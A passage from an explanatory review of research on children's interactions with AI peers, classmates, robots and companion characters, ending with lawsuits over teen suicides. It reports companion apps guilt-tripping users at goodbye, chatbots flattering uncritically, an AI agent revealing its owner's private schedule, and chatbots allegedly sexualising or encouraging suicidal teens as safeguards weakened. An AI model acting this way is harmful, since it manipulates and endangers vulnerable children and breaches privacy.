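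The children in Zheng and colleagues' study sent 17.5 messages each on average, or about 385 in all. They received at least 717, so they wrote at most 35% of all the messages. One child sent 79 messages, and at least one sent none.

Counting messages also understates an AI's share of the conversation if its messages are long. Suppose the children's messages average eight words and the AI's are 60 words long, the limit for the mentor in Lilo. An AI that answers one in ten of the children's messages writes 60 of every 140 words, or 43%.

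Researchers have some reason to worry when an AI does a large share of the talking. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) cites research in which learners risked engaging only superficially when an agent dominated the discussion. Children can dominate a group too, and Lyu and colleagues note that one voice often comes to dominate mathematics groups. A developer can at least make an AI talk less in every group at once. But an AI that says little can still have a large influence, because a single message that gives the answer can end a discussion among four children who were about to work it out.

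### Practising a quarrel with Lilo

Elbaum and colleagues tested Lilo with 28 children aged 9 to 11, 17 girls and 11 boys, in individual sessions of about an hour over Zoom. The experimenter asked each child to imagine that Sagi and Reut were their own friends. A parent helped with the phone and then left the room. The child answered questions, then spent up to about 20 minutes trying to settle the quarrel over Sagi's boys-only party. Afterward, the child answered the questions again and talked about the experience.

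The orchestrator, which coordinated the characters, also decided after each message whether the mentor should comment and which traffic-light colour the comment should have. The mentor used red to ask the child to stop and reconsider, yellow to ask the child to think about the other side, and green to confirm that the message was constructive. For example, the message "Not everyone needs to be invited to everything" would get a red comment.

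The mentor commented 181 times in the 26 sessions with complete records, giving 83 green lights, 71 yellow and 27 red. Every session started at the hardest difficulty level, where 18% of the comments were green, compared with 88% at the easiest. This difference may not mean that the children improved as they went along, because the orchestrator both chose the colours and lowered the difficulty after constructive messages. Both percentages therefore depend on the same program's assessment of what the child wrote.

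The table gives the ratings behind the children's gain in confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you cope if someone treated you unpleasantly on WhatsApp? | 4.85 | 5.77 | 0.001 |
| Could you respond if someone treated another child that way? | 4.58 | 5.38 | 0.006 |
| How easily could you spot such behaviour? (lower means more easily) | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.314 |

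The children came away more confident about how they would respond, but what they said they would do hardly changed. Both before and after, their most common choices if someone insulted them were to sort it out privately and to seek help.

A before-and-after design can show that the same children gave different answers an hour later, but not that Lilo was the reason. An hour of thinking about WhatsApp quarrels might have had the same effect without any AI characters. The children may also have wanted to please the experimenter, who read these questions aloud and wrote down the answers. The third question is a poor check on this, because the children already found unpleasant behaviour fairly easy to spot, and a child who simply gave higher numbers the second time would have seemed to get worse at spotting it.

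A comparison group of children who spent the hour discussing the same quarrel with an adult would help to separate these explanations. Even a real gain might be narrow. Elbaum and colleagues cite a randomised trial of simulated conversations for adults, in which skills carried over to new situations but confidence did not. Real friends may also be harder to reconcile than the characters Sagi and Reut. One girl said she had failed to make peace between her friends that day, but thought she had learned how after helping "someone who isn't real".

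### What made Sagi and Reut seem real

Elbaum and colleagues analysed 17 of the interviews. Most of these children thought Sagi and Reut were within a year of their own age and said that they sounded like real children, often because the characters argued. Most thought of the mentor as an adult, such as a parent or teacher. The children therefore tended to see the peers and the mentor differently, although the same language model produced all three characters.

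The same feature could make the characters seem real to one child but not to another. Some children found the characters' writing natural, while others thought they didn't talk like people. Several took the characters' stubbornness as a sign that they were real children, but one child said that real friends usually change their minds eventually and these two wouldn't.

One girl noticed that neither character remarked on her use of the word "empathetic". She said real children would have told her it sounded grown-up. Such teasing is one way a group enforces its norms, and a character that lets everything pass is easier to talk to but less like a classmate.

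Elbaum and colleagues conclude that designers should not make simulated peers as humanlike as possible, because the children could find the characters credible while knowing they were AI. That seems reasonable for a practice chat, but the study did not measure whether children who found the characters more realistic participated or learned more.

Some children wanted more characters in the chat. One compared the three-person chat with the 24 children in her class group, and children also wanted a position somewhere between Sagi's and Reut's. Others wanted Lilo's help during real quarrels. The researchers advise against combining practice with help in real quarrels, because a bad suggestion does no harm in a practice chat but could make a child lose a friend in a real one.

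### Virtual classmates who need help

Peers4U places a child in a working group with four virtual classmates. Zheng and colleagues tested it with 22 children aged 6 to 8 in a Chinese city. Each child first solved a subtraction problem alone by moving objects on the screen, drawing, writing or speaking. The software estimated what the child understood and used that estimate to give each virtual classmate a set of solutions. "Leading" classmates were given methods the child had not used, while "struggling" ones had incomplete or faulty work and asked the child for help. Many of the solutions came from a research collection of children's work with identifying details removed, so a virtual classmate could be showing a real child's work.

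Half the children joined four leading classmates, and half joined two leading and two struggling ones. In the all-leading groups, eight of 11 children went back and made a total of 22 extra solutions, while three of 11 in the mixed groups made seven. But the children in the mixed groups were more willing to learn with the same classmates again. Seven children said they enjoyed teaching or helping, and one discovered his own mistake only while explaining the problem to a struggling classmate.

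Both differences were statistically reliable, but with only 11 children in each group, a few unusually keen ones could have affected the results a lot. Making more solutions also doesn't necessarily mean understanding more. All 20 children who took a test afterwards answered correctly, and 11 improved in some way over their first attempt, such as by using a new method. No children practised without classmates, so the extra practice may explain the improvement.

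The clearest results concern whom a message addressed. The table shows how often the children answered a question.

| Question addressed to | Answered by the child |
|---|---|
| Another virtual classmate, in the group chat | 0 of 19 |
| The whole group | 80 of 277 (29%) |
| The child, in the group chat | 42 of 61 (69%) |
| The child, in a private chat | 65 of 85 (76%) |

A child who never answers an open question may still answer one meant for her. When the child ignored a new topic in the group chat, the classmates could try twice more, usually with easier questions and sometimes with one aimed directly at her. This raised the share of topics she joined from 29% to 69%. The wording can't explain the whole increase, because the later questions also gave her more time and more prompting. One teacher whom Zheng and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an introverted child may learn by listening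 while others ask.

Zheng and colleagues designed the classmates' topics around the child's learning. For comparison, they had the software write alternative messages in which each classmate pursued its own interests. Two experienced teachers rated both versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the topics designed around the child. They found 43 of the 157 alternatives inappropriate, and 31 of those gave the child little to do, often because one classmate was mainly talking to another.

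This is a sensible choice for a lesson, but it makes the group less like a group of children. Real classmates pursue their own interests, and a 7-year-old among them has to find a way into a conversation that isn't about her. The teachers rated the alternatives but the children never encountered them, so nobody knows how the children would have responded.

### When a simulated group upsets a child

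Some children had strong feelings about their virtual classmates. One boy grew impatient as the messages and voices kept coming, covered his ears and asked to stop. Another was tense until the lesson ended, then relaxed and spent a long time looking through the classmates' work. A third child, whose groupmates were all software, had made two solutions and worried about "falling behind everyone".

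A girl was delighted when an AI classmate used the same method she had, then angry when it praised a different method. She ignored several topics in a row and came back only after telling the group that she was angry because "they all said things that did not support her". The software responded to her silence by sending more messages, whereas a teacher would have noticed it and could have asked why she had gone quiet.

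These are three or four children out of 22, and children get upset in ordinary group work too. But an AI group adds the difficulty that its members can all take the same side at once, which produced conformity in the robot experiments. Zheng and colleagues suggest that AI classmates should acknowledge a child's feelings and try to repair the relationship, though a button that silences them all would be a simpler remedy.

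It is also unclear how well children this young understand who is in the group. In an earlier trial with eight children aged 5 to 7, the researchers did not say beforehand that the classmates were AI. In the main study, one girl wanted to play with the classmates in person. When she learned they were virtual, she asked her mother to buy the whole setup.

### Fair shares and cooperation

In a game, children also have to decide whether to treat an AI member fairly. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* (Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues, 2025), 147 children aged 5 to 12 played an ultimatum game with a robot and with another child. In this game, one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The players took turns proposing over repeated rounds, so a child could respond to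 a stingy offer with another.

The children reciprocated about as much with the robot as with the other child. Those aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older children, whether their partner was a child or the robot. Leisten and colleagues take this as a sign that what psychologists know about how children interact with each other can help explain how they interact with robots.

Children may play similarly with a robot and with another child, yet still think the robot deserves less. In a repeated game, any partner might refuse a stingy offer, so generosity can be good strategy. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* examined children's judgments when they had nothing to gain or lose. In its two experiments, 273 children aged 4 to 9 heard about an unequal division between a child and either another child or a robot. They considered it less unfair for a robot to get the smaller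 share than for a child to, and this difference was greater among older children.

A robot's treatment of one child can also affect how the next child treats it. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested this with 131 children aged 8 to 10 and analysed the 116 sessions that followed the procedure.

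Each child could keep three LEGO bricks or risk them in a joint game with the robot. If she took the risk, she ended up with five bricks if the robot did too and none if it didn't. A child who wanted as many bricks as possible should take the risk only if she thought the robot was more than 60% likely to do the same, because a 60% chance of five bricks is worth three on average. The bricks went towards the group's shared goal, a tower.

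Before playing, each child watched the robot play with another child, who had secret instructions to cooperate. Of the children who saw the robot cooperate, 81% then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who saw it keep its bricks.

The children clearly paid attention to the robot's record, but it is less certain that they were rewarding and punishing it. A child who only expected the robot to repeat its behavior would make the same choices to protect her own bricks. A game in which helping the robot meant giving something up and getting nothing back would test reciprocity better. No children watched a human player, so the experiment also can't show whether children judge robots and people by the same standard.

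Neto and colleagues then simulated a robot that plays a long series of such children and learns from its winnings. On the experiment's figures, a robot that always cooperates averages about four bricks a round (81% of five), compared with three if it always keeps its own. Robots using two common learning methods, which the researchers had tuned for this game, mostly learned to cooperate, but a third method needed a larger reward to do so reliably. A toy that learns from playing with children could become selfish even where cooperating would win it more, depending on how its makers programmed it to learn.

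### Bringing in a child whom others leave out

An AI member might notice that one child has said nothing and invite her to speak. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) lists more equal participation as a possible benefit of AI peers, but also raises worries that students will depend on them and lose autonomy. The reply rates in Peers4U suggest that a direct question would often work. But answering a virtual classmate when no other children are in the group is much easier than speaking up in front of three children who have just ignored you.

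Robots have had some success in helping real children resolve conflicts with each other. Elbaum and colleagues describe earlier work with Keepon, a small robot that stepped into young children's quarrels as they happened and prompted them to resolve them more constructively. This kind of mediator doesn't have to be a peer, and may do better if the children don't see it as one, since it has no stake in the outcome.

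PeerGPT, an AI agent for children's group activities, has taken part as both a moderator and an ordinary participant. Lyu and colleagues report that it had problems with timing and authority, both of which would matter for a child on the edge of a group. An invitation that comes too early interrupts her while she is working up the courage to speak, and one from an agent that the other children don't respect may draw attention to her without getting her a turn. The others might also leave it to the agent to invite her. A good test would be whether they still include her the next day, when the agent is not there.

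An AI could also leave a child out. Neto and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which children chose to join a group of robots after seeing those robots exclude another child. A robot that treats one child badly may therefore stay popular with the others, although in the brick game the robot did lose some trust.

### How groups make rules for an AI member

Children know roughly what to expect of a new child who joins their game, but nobody has such expectations of an AI. The closest account of how a group develops them, *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), is about adults. It describes Liv, an AI agent with a name, a picture, a phone number and a lasting memory. Leonardo Borges built Liv and added it to nine of his WhatsApp and Signal groups, which had some 15 to 20 members between them. The account covers two months of use and includes written interviews with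 12 members.

Each group worked out its own approach. In one, Borges asked each member whether they were comfortable with Liv. In another, members first demanded to know who Liv was. The Portuguese-speaking group became shy, and some friends set up a separate chat just to try to break the agent. Members tested Liv by asking for gossip and Borges's bank details, and its refusals helped at least one of them decide how to approach it. The groups had to settle whether anyone could tell Liv to be quiet, whether ignoring it was rude, and whether its opinions counted as Borges's own.

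That last question was hard to answer because Liv's messages looked the same whether Borges had asked for them, given a general instruction weeks earlier, or had nothing to do with them. Children could run into the same problem. If one child's AI insults another child, its owner can say the AI acted on its own, and the others can't check.

Members also came to see Liv as one of them. When someone summoned Meta AI into a chat, a member told it, "you're excused, please leave", while Liv stayed. This happened only once, but it fits the idea that people accept a particular character as a member, not AI in general. Borges and Gill cite another study in which people felt bad after ignoring an AI in a discussion. In a third study, on brainstorming, participants preferred working with an AI agent but found its unprompted contributions overwhelming.

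These findings are suggestive at best for children. Borges built Liv, sells a product based on it and analysed the material himself. People who disliked the idea may have left or never answered him. The members were his friends and could leave whenever they liked. A 10-year-old whose class organises everything in one chat can't easily leave, and has less say than an adult if a popular classmate decides to keep the AI.

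### Members who never agreed to the AI

One of Borges's friends shared a photo of her baby in a group chat and was hurt when Liv, the AI in the group, didn't react to it. The friend had agreed to have Liv there, but she wasn't thinking about what happened to the photo, which the software processed and could store in a memory that belonged to Borges alone. Borges and Gill therefore distinguish consent to an AI's presence from consent to it processing what people say. They argue that most people who agree to "an AI in the chat" imagine an assistant whose memory belongs to the person talking to it.

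Information can also leak the other way. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges was free apart from a family call at 11 p.m. Liv was only trying to help with the plans, and nobody had broken into anything. A toy that remembers a child's secrets could likewise reveal them when her friends come round to play.

Developers can prevent some of this. ChatGPT's group chats did not draw on memories from members' private chats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches group chats in ChatGPT worldwide*, and Borges and Gill add that ChatGPT did not form new memories from the group. Users under 18 also got automatic content restrictions. Those restrictions limit what a child sees, but they don't help a child who doesn't want an AI to read her messages.

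Consent is harder to obtain for a class group chat than for a chat with one child. Of the 26 children in Elbaum and colleagues' survey, 17 had a WhatsApp group that included everyone in their class. The researchers got permission from the parents of each child who used Lilo, which was enough because the chat contained no other children. In a group of 24, one child who brings in an AI exposes 23 others to it, and getting consent would mean contacting their 23 families. If one family refused, the group would have to keep the AI out, or the software would have to skip that child's messages and follow the conversation without them.

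Borges and Gill propose that everyone in a group should know that an AI is present and what it can access, that the AI should reveal only limited private information, and that members should be able to restrict it regardless of what its owner wants. They also want developers to consider people who grow attached to an agent they never chose. For children, an AI that reads only the messages addressed to it is probably the safest for privacy. But it could not notice that a child had stopped talking, so a school that wants it to bring in quiet children has to let it read every child's messages.

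## How children come to treat an AI character as a friend

Children can grow fond of a character they know is a machine. The woman who was hurt when Liv ignored her baby photo also knew that Liv was software. Children have long formed one-sided bonds, which psychologists call parasocial relationships, with television characters. Shah and Murphy-Reuter point out that an AI toy differs because it responds to what a particular child says. Nobody has followed a group of children from their first conversation with such a character to a settled friendship, so the account below combines studies of people of different ages, many of them adults.

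### From first conversation to habit

The first attraction of an AI character is that a child can talk to it on a phone at any hour, even when classmates are at home, asleep or playing with someone else. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, describes such products as frictionless and without the boundaries of a healthy relationship.

The character also tends to agree with the child. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), adolescents read a conversation between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. The chatbot ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens." It has only the student's account, while a friend from the same class might know that the student had talked over everybody else.

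Memory makes later conversations with an AI character feel personal. If the software stores the name of a child's hamster, the character can ask about the hamster a week later. The same question from a person would show that they had paid attention, but the character needs only a saved line of text. Researchers can still only guess how much memory adds to a child's attachment, and Kim and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary memory separately from other friendly cues.

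Apparent self-disclosure can also lead children to treat a character as a friend. Human friends confide in each other, and one person's admission encourages the other to share something too. A character can start this exchange by claiming feelings, as Robovie did when it said it was scared of the closet.

The child may confide in the character in return. Radesky and colleagues say that teenagers tell chatbots things they fear a person would judge them for. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey by Young life, a Christian youth organisation, of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. Most of those with an AI companion said it was easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

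Some children see a potential friend even in an AI that can hardly hold a conversation, as was the case with voice assistants in 2021. Radesky and colleagues cite a study from that year in which 65% of children aged 6 to 10 thought a familiar voice assistant could be a friend, 48% thought it would be good to spend time with when lonely, and 41% thought they could trust it with a secret.

Treating a character as a friend becomes a habit with repeated use. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. Some products also make it harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to a goodbye with emotional pressure, such as making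 the user feel guilty. These tactics kept people talking longer.

The steps need not come in this order. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed adult users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who used it more intensively at the start confided in it more a year later, but those who confided more at the start did not go on to use it more intensively. Intensive use therefore seems to lead to confiding, at least in adults.

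### A caring chatbot and a plain one

Kim and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's manner of speaking contributes to children treating it as a friend. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, through an online research panel. Everyone read two conversations about the ignored student, in random order. GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations, which were almost the same length.

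One chatbot used a relational style, presenting itself as a caring friend with feelings of its own ("I hate that happened to you"). The other used what the researchers call a transparent style. It said that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students go through or what research shows. Both encouraged the student to speak to the group again.

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents, for their child |
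|---|---|---|
| Relational | 67% | 53% |
| Transparent | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

These percentages exclude anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Among the adolescents, 27 wanted neither, compared with about 35 who preferred the transparent one. More than half of the parents also chose the relational style, so the adolescents were not simply choosing something adults would forbid.

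The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 after reading its conversation.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The result for closeness is the strongest. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful is doubtful. They base it on the difference not being statistically significant (p = 0.082), but a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality, and the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which they treat as real. Trust is also missing from their list of results that held up in additional checks.

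The conversations differ in more than the chatbot's claims about itself. The student has an "awful" day in the relational version and one that "wasn't good" in the transparent version, and thanks only the relational chatbot. The transparent chatbot is also stiff and refers to itself as "it". A chatbot could say it has no feelings and still sound friendly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of honesty from the effect of a cold manner.

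The adolescents also did not talk to either chatbot. They rated each one on a scale from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close", and a 12-year-old could give a high rating because the chatbot seemed close to the student in the story. The experiment shows which style appeals to adolescents at first sight, but not whether they would become attached to a chatbot that uses it.

### Who preferred the caring chatbot

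Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational style reported poorer family relationships, and the adolescents themselves reported more stress and anxiety. The scales have an average of 50 in the reference population and a standard deviation of 10.

| Average score | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationships (higher is better) | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
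| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Their peer relationships were also poorer, by about 4 points, but only compared with adolescents who liked both styles equally. Preference was not reliably linked to depressive symptoms, or to social isolation once the researchers compared the groups pair by pair.

Two-thirds of the adolescents who expressed a preference chose the relational style, and their average anxiety was close to normal. They were more anxious than the few who chose the transparent chatbot mostly because those few were unusually calm. Kim and colleagues' description of the relational style as especially appealing to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents is therefore rather strong.

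The study also can't show which came first, because the researchers measured everything in a single survey of about 15 minutes. An anxious 13-year-old who gets little support at home may like a chatbot that claims to care. But 58% of the sample had used a companion app, so months with such chatbots may already have drawn some adolescents away from their families and taught them to prefer that style. Something else, such as how their parents raised them, could also affect both. Most of the links remained when the researchers took account of whether an adolescent had used a companion app, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but whether someone has ever used an app is a crude measure of its effect on them.

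### Loneliness over time

In the largest recent survey, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a companion reported more loneliness. The researchers caution that they cannot tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or other circumstances explain the link.

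Most of these young people also had close in-person friends. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), 93% had such a friend in the typical country. If 93% of a group have a close in-person friend and 33% use an AI companion, at least 26 of every 33 companion users must also have such a friend. Opinions of the companions were mostly lukewarm, although almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

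In 14 of the 16 countries, the survey drew its samples from opt-in online panels, so the percentages may not hold for all young people there. Even so, the survey suggests that AI matters less to young people's wellbeing than their home lives do. Those who felt safe at home, had comfortable family finances and were close to a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite situation.

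Studies that question the same people more than once can better show whether poor mental health leads to AI use or the reverse. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that such studies of adolescents are rare. It describes one from China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* reports a similar one-way effect, explained partly by a wish to escape from problems and a wish for company. These findings favour the view that troubled adolescents seek out AI, but they don't show that companion characters are harmless, because dependence on AI can include relying on a chatbot for homework.

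Evidence from adults is mixed on whether loneliness follows social use of chatbots or precedes it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not reliably predict feeling disconnected. Because the results depended on the measure, they are weak support for either direction. The researchers also urged caution because their analyses were exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

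### Time taken from other children

People who worry about AI friends often argue that time with a character displaces time with other children, so the child gets less practice at friendship. Friends then seem like harder work than the character, and the child turns to it more. Zhang and colleagues add that other children lose out too, because a boy who spends every afternoon with a character isn't available to play with the boy next door.

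The study by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct test of the first step, though all the participants were adults. Of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 answered again after about a year. At that point, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues say that less in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot engagement and well-being.

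The researchers' figures don't support the claim that the link runs mainly through in-person time. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the part that runs through in-person time is about −0.02, and the remaining part is −0.05 or −0.06. The remaining part is larger, though not statistically significant. The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so this part of the study can't show whether chatbot use or less time with people came first. People who already see few others may talk to chatbots because their evenings are free.

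Experiments have not found much displacement so far, though they too tested adults over short periods. In a trial listed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chats had no significant effect on their social lives, and the word games were more habit-forming. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no significant difference to loneliness or to how much people socialised. Everyone in that trial had a chatbot, so it can't show how having one compares with having none.

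How an AI character affects a child's friendships depends largely on what it replaces. About six in ten of the young people in the Gallup survey often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, according to Gault. If a 15-year-old talks to a character instead of watching short videos, she takes no time away from her friends. The argument that characters displace friends is stronger for a 7-year-old who takes a talking toy to a playdate.

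### Company for children who have none

The compensation argument concerns children who have no friends for an AI character to displace. For a girl whom nobody sits with at lunch, a character that listens may be better than having no one to talk to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking with a person. In a large study of Japanese adults described in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest participants.

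*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse depended more on AI. The researchers suggest that a predictable, uncritical listener may appeal to them, though they did not measure why the adolescents used AI. Telling a child to talk to her family instead would be poor advice if people at home are mistreating her.

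Children who feel better after a conversation with an AI character may not be better off over the long term, however. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika. The users wrote increasingly about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups.

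The two arguments can both be right about different children, or about the same child at different times. A lonely 12-year-old may feel better for a month and then stop looking for someone to sit with. The evidence for short-term comfort is fairly good in adults, but none of these studies shows whether a character helps a friendless child make friends. A useful trial would record both how the child feels at the time and whom she plays with six months later.

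### A friend that never needs anything

An AI character can leave gaps in what a child learns even if it doesn't reduce the time the child spends with other children. In the relational conversation that Kim and colleagues used, every line is about the student's bad day. The student never has to ask how the chatbot's day went, notice that it has gone quiet, or hold back a complaint because the chatbot has a worse one.

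Radesky and colleagues argue that teenagers who avoid being vulnerable with people miss experiences that build trust and social competence. This is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has measured the loss. Children have always played with dolls that need nothing, and they still learn to get on with each other, presumably because they also have siblings and classmates. The two children who put Gremmy to bed were also practising a kind of care, though they could stop whenever they got bored.

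A developer could give a character needs, but that may be worse than giving it none. A companion that says it will be lonely when a child leaves uses the tactic the audit found in five of six apps. A child who stays to comfort it learns to give in to guilt, and the company gets a longer session. She has some obligation to a real friend in need, because the friend goes without if she ignores the need.

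Research has paid little attention to how children come to treat AI characters as friends. The Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 5% explored relationships and attachment, according to Shah and Murphy-Reuter.

### The DOSAD framework

Friendship with a character also makes other risks worse. Radesky and colleagues group the dangers of social AI under the acronym DOSAD. They define social AI as tools that run on a language model and imitate human social behaviour, which includes a general assistant that chats in a friendly tone.

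| Risk | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Data harvesting and privacy | A "gaming buddy" learns when a child is most likely to buy something | Limits on collecting data and targeting minors |
| Overtrust | A child follows bad advice from a character they love | Safety testing, and designs that help users think for themselves |
| Sexual interactions | A character grooms a child | No sexual or sensual content at all |
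| Attachment and manipulation | A company puts a paywall between a child and a character | Rapport only where it serves a purpose such as tutoring |
| Dependence and compulsive use | Notifications and constant replies keep a teenager coming back | Fewer features that prolong use, and help with building skills |

The framework is an expert opinion for doctors, published in a pediatric journal in May 2026 and presented as preliminary. It doesn't estimate how common each harm is. It is mainly useful for showing how the risks connect, since a child attached to a character will tell it more and doubt it less. For teenagers who seek out AI companionship, it advises doctors to look for the underlying difficulty and help them find offline activities that match their interests.

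### When the character is taken away

A company can end a child's friendship with an AI character by shutting the character down. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after failing to raise money. It made Moxie, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10 that cost about $800. Because Moxie depended on the company's servers, it would soon stop working. Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain it. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill keep their robots running.

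The videos can't show how many children grieved or for how long, because parents had little reason to film children who weren't upset. Although children also cry over a lost teddy bear, distress at separation is one sign psychologists use to recognise attachment, so these reactions are better evidence of a bond than any rating of a written conversation.

Losing Moxie also differed from losing a toy bear. A parent can search for a bear or buy another, and a child can go on pretending that it talks. Moxie's body stayed in the bedroom, but its speech depended on a server that the family didn't control. The paywall that worries Radesky and colleagues relies on the same lack of control, but parents could get the character back by paying.

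## Incidents with companion apps, toys and game characters

Moxie's shutdown upset children, but the most serious incidents happened while AI characters were working normally. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, in which each side quotes the messages that help its case, and from adults who posed as children to see how a character would respond. No court has ruled on whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths described below.

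### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, started using Character.AI in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. For months he had exchanged messages with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that the character had posed as his lover and had sexual conversations with him, and that the company had offered the app to minors despite knowing the dangers.

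The published messages are less one-sided than a summary of the lawsuit suggests. When Sewell mentioned suicide, the character told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. It discouraged him as a lover in a story would, but did not direct him to anyone who could help. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to it, and it urged him to come. The reply fit a love story, but a person who remembered the earlier conversation might have been alarmed by his message.

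The messages are well documented, but their role in his death is unclear. Sewell had also been in trouble at school, and a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Her ruling applied only to that stage of the case and did not decide whether the app had harmed him. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will hear the evidence in her case.

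When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that pointed users to a suicide helpline if they wrote about self-harm. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In October 2025 it said that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use characters in other ways, such as to make videos and stories.

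The last change removed the conversations, so it did not need a filter to catch the dangerous ones, but it does require the company to know who is under 18. Parents had also received little warning about the app. A mother who testified to a Senate subcommittee as "Jane Doe" said Apple's store had presented it as "fun and safe" for ages 12 and up, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025).

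### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app, for homework. His father told the same subcommittee that it became Adam's closest companion within a few months and that it insisted it knew him better than his brother did, Newsday reported. In *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025), his father accused ChatGPT of coaching Adam towards suicide for months.

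Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from people close to him, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI responded in November that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). According to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT that people in his life had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

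Both accounts could be largely accurate, since a chatbot can give a helpline number 100 times over several months and give dangerous replies in between. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, and it denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

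Outsiders can't yet read the whole record to settle the matter. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had filed the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

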